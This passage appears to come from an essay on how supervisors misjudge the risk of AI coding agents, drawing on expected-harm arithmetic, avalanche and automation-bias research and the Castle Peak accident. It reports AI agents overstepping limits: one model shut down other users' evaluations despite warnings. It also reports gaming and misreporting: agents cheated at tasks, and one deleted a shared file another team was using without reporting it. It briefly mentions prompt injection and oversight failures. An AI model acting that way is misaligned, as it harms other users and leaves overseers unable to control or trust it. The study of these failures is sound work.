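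The record may also consist mostly of work unlike the task the agent is about to do. Suppose that of the agent's 5,000 clean actions, 4,988 were reading files, editing code and running tests, and 12 were migrations. Only those 12 are relevant to the next migration, and the exact bound on the failure rate is 22%. If all 12 ran on test databases, the supervisor has no direct evidence about live ones. The 12 also aren't independent if the agent reused the same script each time. If the developer has since replaced the AI model behind the agent, part of the record comes from a different system.

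A supervisor has no formula for deciding which past actions are similar enough to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Ebert (2018) notes in *Bayesian reasoning in avalanche terrain* that it affects statistical information in general. Counting every action gives the supervisor a large number that is weak evidence about migrations, but there may be no past migrations on this live database to count instead.

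Formal safety tests depend on a similar assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers split the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If any failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent would keep its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

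### Failures that nobody notices

A migration that loses 30 rows out of two million may cause no complaint for months, and until then it counts as a success. Suppose the supervisor notices only one serious failure in ten. After 5,000 actions with no failure noticed, the probability that the agent is careful is 0.61, compared with 0.99 if the supervisor could notice every serious failure. Those 5,000 actions provide only as much evidence as 500 would with every failure noticed.

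Finding an agent's failures can take separate work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) analyzed 5,001 sessions with AI agents. The original scores measured only whether each session had succeeded overall, so the researchers used a second AI model to look for specific failures. They then calculated an upper bound on the chance of meeting a type of failure that had not appeared before. The bound is useful, but it depends on the second model recognizing the failures that have already happened.

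Feedback can also make a good warning look useless. Ebert imagines a careful skier who tests slopes on a day of moderate danger, when perhaps 1 slope in 400 would slide. The test flags 80% of the dangerous slopes, but also 10% of the safe ones. Since nearly all slopes are safe, only about 1 in 50 of those flagged would slide. The careful skier stays off the flagged slopes, watches reckless skiers cross them unharmed, and may decide the test is worthless. Yet on these assumptions a flagged slope is about 35 times as likely to slide as an unflagged one. A supervisor who overrides a warning about an agent's command and sees nothing break could make the same mistake.

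### Near misses that look like successes

When luck prevents a visible failure from causing harm, people sometimes count it as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure. The participants apparently judged the manager by the outcome, even when chance had helped to produce it.

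In further studies, people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people without it. They felt the risk was lower, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A supervisor might correctly say that the agent fails once in 1,000 actions and still approve a script because it no longer feels dangerous, so a questionnaire about probabilities alone could fail to detect overtrust.

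Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and protected themselves more when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. When Amazon's hidden copy saved Grigorev's database, for example, one observer could have concluded that cloud data is hard to lose and another that the school nearly lost everything.

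Evidence from real evacuations is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha missed in 1996 shortly before Hurricane Fran approached. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha only slightly influenced people's decisions about Fran. A false alarm differs from a near miss because the people who left had protected themselves, but the study is a reason not to assume that every harmless outcome makes people careless.

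Near misses could greatly change the calculation for an agent. Suppose two of the 5,000 clean actions deleted live data, and the company lost nothing only because someone happened to have copied it that morning. If the supervisor counts both as clean, the probability that the agent is careful is 0.99, but if they count both as failures, it is 0.47, slightly below where it started. Most near misses are probably less dramatic. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen write in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that the common kind are small failures in daily business that do no immediate harm and often pass without comment.

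Developers can partly avoid this problem by measuring how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful response, even if most responses to it were safe. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries, so they could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. A supervisor usually sees each action run only once, so they learn that a migration worked but not how likely it was to fail. Ebert advises asking a potential ski partner how they avoid avalanches, as well as whether they have avoided them so far.

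## When the expert is skilled: greater ability and greater exposure

A supervisor can be right that a new agent is more careful than the one it replaced and still end up with more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company shared only with selected partners, explains this with an analogy to mountaineering guides. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs. The added scope and skill "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

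Anthropic used the comparison to reconcile two judgments about the model. On almost every measure the company had, Mythos Preview was its best-aligned release, meaning its behavior came closest to what its developers intended. Yet Anthropic believed the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. A more capable model does more damage when it acts wrongly. It often picks methods that are less intuitive to an average user, so a casual look reveals less. And because it usually does well, people have a reason to give it more freedom and watch it less closely. Anthropic's own staff often gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less.

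The company observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. A less capable agent might have failed to stop any evaluations.

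Anthropic did not know how much risk these versions posed when it began using them. Every version scored as less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests that isolated the model's tendencies. A 24-hour review before internal release also missed the most worrying behavior, partly because testers struggle to imitate long sessions on networked computers. The risk came mostly from what the model could now do and what people now used it for.

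Anthropic rated the total risk as very low, though higher than for previous models. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, and it rests on judgment rather than measurement because Anthropic did not quantify how much exposure or severity had grown.

### Expected harm and the break-even point

The guide comparison can be written as a formula:

Expected harm = number of actions × chance of failure × severity

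Severity is how much harm a failure would do, in any convenient unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old agent fails in 2% of its actions, and the supervisor gives it only routine work, where a failure does 1 unit of harm. A new agent fails in 0.2% of its actions, so the supervisor lets it work on the live database, where a failure does 50 units. Expected harm per action rises fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10 units, even though the new agent fails a tenth as often.

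| | Actions | Chance of failure | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, routine work | 100 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| New agent, routine work | 100 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2 |
| New agent, live database | 100 | 0.2% | 50 | 10 |
| New agent, live database, more work | 300 | 0.2% | 50 | 30 |

If *n*, *p* and *s* stand for the number of actions, the chance of failure and the severity, the two agents do equal harm when

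(n₂ / n₁) × (s₂ / s₁) = p₁ / p₂

where 1 marks the old agent and 2 the new one. The new agent fails a tenth as often, so the number of actions multiplied by their severity can grow tenfold before the supervisor is worse off than before. If the number of actions stays the same and severity rises to 50, the failure rate would have to fall to 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

Few supervisors would move an agent entirely from routine work to live databases. If the new agent does some of each and fails equally often at both, expected harm stays below the old level as long as less than about 18% of its actions are on live databases. The guide effect is therefore not inevitable, since an agent that mostly does its old job more reliably and only occasionally does a dangerous task can still reduce total harm.

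The failure rate in the formula is the rate after any checking. If the supervisor used to catch nine in ten of the old agent's failures before they did damage, only 0.2% of its actions did harm. If the supervisor then stopped checking because the new agent fails in only 0.2% of its actions, the rate of harm would be no lower than before, even on routine work.

Expected harm can rise without anyone misjudging the risk, since a supervisor may knowingly accept more risk for a more valuable result. The supervisor's perception of risk becomes distorted if they notice that failures have become rarer but overlook how much worse those failures have become. In the example, they would then think the risk was ten times lower when it had risen fivefold.

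The supervisor's experience encourages this mistake. The old agent has a 13% chance of completing 100 actions without a failure, while the new one has an 82% chance. After the new agent has taken 100 actions on the live database, the supervisor has most likely seen no failures, and probably remembers a couple of small ones by the old agent. Judging by incidents alone, they would conclude that the change had made the company safer.

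### Who would otherwise do the work

The arithmetic so far compares a new agent with an old one. If someone has to run the live migration anyway, the better comparison is between the agent and the engineer who would otherwise do it. If the engineer would get it wrong 1 time in 200, expected harm is 0.25 units when the engineer runs it and 0.10 when the agent does. Giving the migration to the agent therefore increases the expected harm from the agent's work but reduces the company's total.

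Capable agents increase total risk when they lead people to attempt dangerous tasks they would otherwise have avoided, or to attempt them with fewer checks. A company that would never have restructured its payment tables by hand may do so because the agent makes it look easy. Guides can have the same effect. A guide probably makes clients safer if they would otherwise have gone into the same terrain alone, but exposes other clients to risk they would have avoided by staying at home.

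In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object to the mountaineering comparison itself. They argue that it treats risk as something an expert and a client negotiate, as if people chose to go up the mountain. They think people are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine and to some extent the plane itself.

They have a point about the people who bear much of the harm, such as the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS and had no say in what its coding agent did. But a supervisor can refuse an approval request, which makes them more like the guide's client than an airline passenger. The formula applies to both because it doesn't depend on whether anyone agreed to the risk.

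### Skill at a task and judgment about its dangers

A supervisor can also mistake an agent's real skill for good judgment about danger, as in the earlier example of excellent migration code that would run on the wrong database.

An agent's skill can vary a lot within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A researcher who had only seen the agents monitor training runs, and expected the same success rate when they wrote this code, would have planned to step in on about 21 of every 100 coding tasks but needed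 to step in on about 75.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats those 75 as failures. Some may have ended well once a person helped, so the figure can't be used as a rate of harm. OpenAI's estimates also don't directly measure judgment about danger. The agents did well at monitoring training runs, which involves spotting problems, and an agent may be better at recognizing a risky command than at writing good code. The estimates support only the narrower conclusion that a high success rate at one technical task is weak evidence of success at another, even within one company.

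When agents improve, people can give them harder work, so the success rate they see rises less than it would have on the same tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones over those months would have seen success rise only from 23% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability.

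Uneven skill is most harmful when an agent is weakest at its most dangerous work. Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are routine, with a failure rate of 0.2% and a severity of 1, and the other 10% are on the live database, with a failure rate of 2% and a severity of 50. The agent's overall failure rate is 0.38%, and the average severity of its actions is 5.9. Multiplying these averages gives an expected harm of about 0.02 per action, apparently no worse than the old agent. Calculating the harm from each type of task separately and adding the results gives 0.10. A supervisor who relies on an overall success rate would therefore underestimate the expected harm more than fourfold.

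Even an agent that recognizes a danger may not avoid it. Anthropic used interpretability methods to examine Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions, and often found representations of rule violation or security risk even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. It is useful for a supervisor to know that an agent can explain the risks of a command, but the supervisor can't tell from this how the agent will behave when that command is the quickest way to finish.

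### Agents that cheat at different rates

A supervisor who has worked with one reliable agent may extend the same trust to another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives a reason for caution. One of its tests measures how often 20 AI models, working as agents, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

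OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a cache, a store of reusable files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A supervisor who looked only at the free space would have thought the agent had done its job well. Supervisors therefore may not be able to tell from ordinary good results which agents cheat.

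Greater ability did not generally go with more cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. By the break-even formula, if a supervisor switched from the older model to the newer one, the number of actions multiplied by their severity could rise to about 3.4 times its old value before expected harm from cheating returned to its old level. But the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the break-even multiple could be from 1.8 to nearly 12, even before allowing for uncertainty about the older model.

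This calculation also assumes that the test rates apply to the supervisor's own work, but the 25 chosen scenarios are not a sample of anyone's workload. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low cheating rate is limited evidence about other dangers. Faisal notes that the models ranked very differently on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it, though they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A supervisor might reasonably choose one agent to read email from strangers and another to clean up a shared server.

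### The Castle Peak avalanche

On February 17, 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak, northwest of Lake Tahoe in California, killed nine people on a guided ski trip. FOX Weather's *Report highlights new details about deadly avalanche in Sierra Nevada* describes a party of 11 clients and four professional guides on the last leg of a three-day tour. Six clients and three guides died, according to The Inertia.

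At 5 a.m. that day, the Sierra Avalanche Center had issued a warning that rated the danger 4 (high). SnowBrains' *10 Skiers Still Missing After Huge Avalanche on Castle Peak, CA* quotes the center's advice against travel "in, near, or below avalanche terrain".

According to the center's investigation, quoted in SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9*, the storm had left 40 inches of settled snow at a nearby weather station by 11 a.m., and wind had piled it deeper on the slope that slid. Two groups from the same guide service had joined up that morning to return from their huts to the road. They crossed a pass, skied down the far side and began climbing west below Perry Peak. This took them into a runout zone, where avalanches from the slopes above come to rest.

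The avalanche came at about 11:30 a.m. and buried 13 of the 15. One guide and one client had fallen behind while fixing a ski binding. When they caught up, they found a debris field and dug out two people whose airways were covered with snow.

Investigators found that the party had traveled through the runout zone when an avalanche was likely to very likely. They also pointed to the size of the party and its failure to expose only one person at a time. The guides apparently knew that practice, since *thoughts on perry peak* (2026), a Sierra Descents blog post, cites a New York Times report that they had spaced the clients out on some of the earlier avalanche terrain. As with the agent that recognizes a danger, knowing the precaution didn't ensure that they took it where it mattered. This evidence doesn't show whether the guides misjudged the slope, lost track of where they were in the storm,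 or had some other reason to stay together.

The guides' skill probably increased the clients' exposure, because many clients would not have attempted a three-day winter trip to remote huts without a guide. Nobody has established what these 11 would have done. PlanetSKI's *Report into Worst US Ski Avalanche Published* (2026) notes that guides in the field communicate with senior guides at the company's base about conditions and routes, so the guides were not making every decision alone.

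Some clients seem to have deferred to the guides. Two survivors told the New York Times that nobody had discussed with the clients the option of staying at the huts until conditions improved. One recalled saying nothing and explained, "I'm not an expert", according to San Francisco Download (2026). But clients pay guides to make such decisions, and while the remark is evidence of deference, it doesn't show that the guides' reputation made the danger seem smaller.

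Much of the decision-making remains unknown. Two weeks after the accident, Sierra Avalanche Center's *Perry Peak Avalanche* (2026) noted that information about the people and decisions involved would take more time. The center's final report, as quoted by SnowBrains, still listed human factors, decision-making and specific travel plans among the unknowns. The report relied heavily on two survivors who had been near the back of the party and had not helped plan the route. Investigators couldn't tell whether the party triggered the avalanche or it released naturally.

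Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional with 35 years of experience, later reviewed the accident using weather data, guide records, GPS tracks and interviews, which can show more of what the guides did and planned. Blackbird Mountain Guides (2026), the company that led the trip, released the review in August and called it the most complete account to date. The company has a stake in how people understand the accident, because it hopes to show in an appeal that it met professional and state standards. Three of the four guides are dead, so no investigator can ask them how dangerous the slope seemed.

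The accident is an example of a party exposed to danger under expert leaders. It doesn't prove that an expert halo played a part, and it can't show whether a party with less skilled leaders would have gone to the huts, turned back or died in the same place.

### What an accident rate would have to count

SnowBrains describes Castle Peak as the deadliest skier or snowboarder avalanche accident in United States history. The only other one in North America to kill as many people was in British Columbia in 1991, on a guided helicopter-skiing trip. These two accidents don't show that guides make skiing more dangerous. Large parties are overrepresented among the deadliest accidents, because an avalanche that catches 13 people can kill more than one that catches two. If guided parties tend to be larger, they could dominate the top of the list even if they rarely had accidents.

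As with McCammon's accident records, the deaths are of little use for judging risk without a count of trips. At the Davos rate of one avalanche death per 70,000 person-days of ski touring, nine deaths would be expected in 630,000 person-days. Guided skiing is safer than that if guided skiers spend more than 630,000 person-days in avalanche terrain for every nine deaths.

Measuring risk per day can also hide good judgment. Suppose a guide halves the risk on each slope but takes clients down six steep slopes in a day, when the same clients would have managed two on their own. The guided day has three times the exposure and 1.5 times the risk. Researchers would correctly conclude that the guide makes skiing safer if they measured risk per slope, but more dangerous if they measured it per day.

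The guide may face a large risk even if each client's risk is small. At the Davos rate, a client on a three-day trip has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of dying in an avalanche, while a guide who works 100 such days in a winter has about a 1 in 700 chance. A guide's death is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem, because some very careful guides will die because they spend so many days in the mountains.

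Supervisors also have to choose what to measure harm against, such as the number of actions or the length of time. An agent's developer may truthfully report fewer failures per action while the company using it suffers more harm per month, because the agent now takes more actions and more dangerous ones. To find out whether the agent has made things better, the supervisor would need to compare the harm with what would have happened if someone else had done the same work, or if nobody had.

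## How trust changes what one supervisor checks and how risky an action seems

Anthropic's staff often checked on Mythos Preview less than on earlier models. Following a single approval from the supervisor's first impression to the final click can help show whether such a change is sensible or comes from misjudging the risk.

### One approval, step by step

In the earlier example of the migration on the live billing database, the supervisor has some idea of how likely the script is to do harm before reading anything, based mostly on what they think of the agent. They then decide whether to check further, for instance by reading the script or running it on a copy of the database. If they check, they may find something wrong. They judge the risk from their first estimate and whatever they find, and approve the request if the risk seems worth taking.

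Trust lowers the supervisor's first estimate of the risk and makes looking further seem less worthwhile, so the supervisor is less likely to find evidence that would correct the estimate. Suppose that 1% of such scripts would destroy data, and that a check exposes 60% of the harmful ones and never raises a false alarm. A wary supervisor who starts at 1%, checks and finds nothing should put the risk at 0.4%. A trusting supervisor who starts at 0.2% and doesn't check stays at 0.2%, which is half the estimate of the supervisor who checked.

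A low first estimate also weakens a warning. If the check also flags 5% of good scripts, a flag raises the wary supervisor's estimate from 1% to about 11%, but the trusting supervisor's only from 0.2% to about 2.3%. With 10,000 units at stake, the expected losses are about 1,080 and 235. If postponing the migration would cost 500 units, the wary supervisor should postpone it. The trusting supervisor would go ahead because their first estimate was too low, even though they updated it correctly.

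### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule covers the decision whether to look. Checking pays when

chance of harm × chance that a check catches it × loss > cost of checking

Suppose the loss is 10,000, a check catches 60% of harmful scripts, and checking costs 20 in the supervisor's time. At the true risk of 1%, a check saves 60 on average, three times its cost. A supervisor who perceives a risk of 0.2% expects it to save only 12, so they skip it.

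| True risk | Expected cost with a check | Expected cost without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 + 40 = 60 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 20 + 8 = 28 | 20 |

The trusting supervisor's mistake raises the expected cost from 60 to 100 per action. The second row shows the opposite mistake, in which the agent is as safe as the trusting supervisor believes and a wary supervisor wastes 8 per action by continuing to check. Overtrust costs more than distrust in this example, but expensive checks or small losses would reverse that.

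The break-even point is a perceived risk of 1 in 300, or about 0.33%. A supervisor whose estimate falls from 1% to 0.4% underestimates the danger but still checks, so the distortion does no harm at this step. A slightly larger drop would stop them from checking at all. An agent's reputation could therefore improve for months without visibly affecting the supervisor's behavior, then change it suddenly.

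Skipping a check or approving an action doesn't prove that the supervisor thought the action was safe. A supervisor who perceived a 1% risk would still think a check wasn't worthwhile if a deadline or approval fatigue raised its cost from 20 to 70. So would a supervisor who cared about only a fifth of the loss because customers would bear the rest.

Supervisors seem to weigh risk against the effort of checking. About 70% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed gave more attention to important or risky work. One interviewee objected that following an agent too closely can defeat the purpose of having one. If perceived risk determines how closely people check, anything that makes work seem less risky should also lead them to look for less evidence.

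### Failing to look, or looking and not believing

A supervisor who approves a harmful script may never have looked for evidence against it, or may have seen the evidence and dismissed it because the agent seemed more reliable. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists used cockpit computers to study which of these happens. They were investigating automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, despite available evidence to the contrary.

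In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and, for another six, gave instructions that contradicted the gauges.

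According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%).

These students underrated the aid. It was right about 94% of the time, and their average guess was about 82%. They still relied on it too much, so overreliance doesn't prove overtrust. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid because of the 12 events it got wrong would have caused more errors on the other 88 than it prevented.

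To find out which step had failed, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew what each source indicated and how reliable it was. They showed no overall preference for the computer and usually chose the more reliable source. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, also found no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw. Choosing on paper is easier than flying, but the results together suggest that the second step, deciding whether to look, is the one that tends to fail.

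Professionals made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A supervisor's stated rule for approving actions may predict what they do just as poorly.

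A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found such complacency in both beginners and experts, and reported that simple practice doesn't cure it. It arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. In the checking rule, this means each check takes more attention away from other work, so complacency doesn't require any particular admiration for the machine.

### Where checks of a coding agent fail

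Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced the steps in people overseeing a coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the required tests didn't catch. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect.

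| Outcome of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A specific check, but for a different problem | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect produced but not recognized | 5 |
| Defect recognized but not fixed | 4 |
| Defect fixed | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. This agrees with Skitka's conclusion, except that most of these participants did run checks, just ones that were unlikely to find the defect.

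The catch rate in these results also varied widely with the type of check. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks (65%) where they tested a specific requirement, but in 2 of the 25 (8%) where their extra checks were less targeted. With a loss of 10,000 and a true risk of 1%, a check that catches 65% of defects saves 65 on average, and one that catches 8% saves 8, less than half its cost of 20. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of specific checks, because better programmers probably choose better checks.

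Participants had little sense of when they had failed, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect or failed to fix it. A generic check may therefore leave a supervisor worse off than no check, if it makes them confident enough to stop looking.

The experiment did not vary how skilled the agent seemed, so it can't show that trust caused these failures. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and others couldn't follow all the code. But one of the 12 other users in the preliminary interviews described the effect of repeated success: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

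A visible failure may briefly reverse this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task where the agent's code visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides more direct evidence that trust reduces the search. Participants who reported more trust in an AI system agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of .43) and used the underlying evidence less (−.29). They used the AI's own explanations slightly more. A supervisor who behaved this way would read the agent's one-line summary of the migration and skip the script. The correlation between trust and use of the evidence is modest, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation.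 The causation may also run the other way, if people who examine the evidence find reasons to trust the AI less.

### Expert advice and the first estimate

Research on human experts provides more evidence about the first estimate of danger. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) proposed in *Perception of Hazards* that when people know little about a hazard, their trust in the authorities managing it determines how risky it seems. People who know the hazard well don't need to rely on the authorities, so their trust should be unrelated to the risk they perceive. Ratings of risks, benefits and trust by 91 participants fitted this pattern. The evidence is correlational, and Siegrist (2021) acknowledges in *Trust and Risk Perception* that the importance of trust for risk perception has often been questioned.

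If the same holds for agents, a good reputation should distort judgment most in supervisors who know little about databases. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted investment decisions, similarly found that participants with less investment expertise moved further toward the AI's advice. The more expert participants rated the AI higher on moral trust even though they moved less, so a trust questionnaire would have wrongly suggested that they were more easily influenced.

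Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people in a way that experience with AI tools doesn't. In the coding study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

Expert advice can also change what people choose. Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009), in *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, scanned the brains of 24 people as they chose between a guaranteed payment and a lottery. On half the trials, the screen showed which option an economist recommended. The researchers had introduced the economist with an impressive list of degrees and appointments. Participants chose the economist's preferred option 72.8% of the time when they could see the advice and 64.1% when they couldn't.

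Without advice, activity in several brain regions rose with the value of the options. With advice, the researchers no longer found this and concluded that people partly hand the valuation over to the expert. If a supervisor did the same, they might approve the migration without estimating its risk. But participants took about 3.5 seconds on average to decide with or without advice, so they don't seem to have saved any time. Regions associated with thinking about other people's beliefs were more active with advice, and participants may have spent the time considering the economist instead of the lottery.

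In this experiment, the economist recommended the certain payment whenever it was at least 200 units of the experimental currency, even over a 99% chance of 1,000. Because this advice was often too cautious, the experiment doesn't show that experts make people take more risks. It also can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of advice in general, because every recommendation came from the same expert.

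A follow-up, *Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to “Experts” in Financial Decision-Making*, compared advice from an expert with advice from a peer. Participants seem to have generally discounted the peer's advice. The paper's suggestion that experts trigger an "obedience reflex" is based on patterns of brain activity, which could have other explanations.

Few experiments have directly measured how risky a proposal seems. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) did, and its participants thought expert advice carried slightly less risk of financial harm than AI advice, by 0.27 standard deviations. The texts also differed, so the expert advice may actually have been safer.

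### How people judge an agent's plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people complete six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Its plans were flawed for the three riskier tasks, such as exchanging currency and paying off a credit card, and correct for the three less risky ones, such as setting an alarm.

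Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones, depending on the task and group. The extra risk and the flaws should both have made people more suspicious, but their trust hardly differed. He and colleagues think the plans' clear structure made them look right even when they were wrong.

Participants who trusted a plan more also saw less risk in the task (a correlation of −.29). This fits the idea that trust lowers people's first estimate of risk, but they may equally have trusted the plans because the tasks already seemed safe. Participants with more experience of language models also saw less risk (−.19), but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

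Giving people more control had mixed effects. When participants could approve or correct each action in a trip booking, the agent completed the task correctly 22% to 23% of the time, up from 3% to 6%. Editing the plan helped a little with the currency exchange but made results worse on the alarm task, because some people introduced errors into a correct plan.

The checking rule leaves out the cost of corrections that ruin good actions. If a supervisor's corrections ruin 1 good action in 100, at a cost of 1,000 each time, a check costs about 30 instead of 20 and is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 0.5%.

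### Changing what people believe about an AI

To show that trust causes any of this, an experimenter has to change people's beliefs about the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close with four experiments. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model, that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the researchers then measured how persuasive it was in the fifth.

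Across the experiments, a model's record affected how often participants followed it only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a previously helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

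Most of the difference came from participants losing trust in bad models. They relied heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less when it proved wrong but not more when it proved right. In the fourth experiment, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. A supervisor may similarly place a good deal of trust in a new agent before seeing any evidence that it is reliable.

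It makes sense to listen more to an adviser who has been right, so the gap between 67% and 21% is not itself a distortion. The experiments show that an AI's visible record strongly affects how much people rely on it. They did not test whether the same action seems less dangerous when an admired agent proposes it, and the participants had nothing to lose by answering a puzzle wrong.

Changing an AI's reputation with a label has had weaker effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which some of 2,610 participants read a warning that the AI tended to flatter its users. The warnings reduced trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and had little effect on how far people followed its advice. This is only weak evidence against a strong causal link between trust and reliance, because the change in trust was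 so small that even a strong link would have changed behavior little.

Apparent competence can also affect unrelated judgments. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) examined more than 2,000 conversations between 115 people and AI models. Participants found more competent models more trustworthy and useful, but also felt closer and more similar to them. This resembles a halo effect, though participants did not rate how well the models judged danger.

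### Distrust of AI

People sometimes trust AI too little. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants read health information labeled as coming from AI or a human, and some of the labels were false. They gave the AI's texts higher trust scores than the human ones (3.85 against 3.62), but they trusted a text less when it was labeled as AI-written (3.67 against 3.80), regardless of who had written it.

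Expertise can make distrust worse. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that experts tend to reject AI advice even when it is better than their own judgment, while novices tend to accept poor advice. An experienced database engineer might therefore be more likely than a beginner to catch a bad migration, but also more likely to block a good one.

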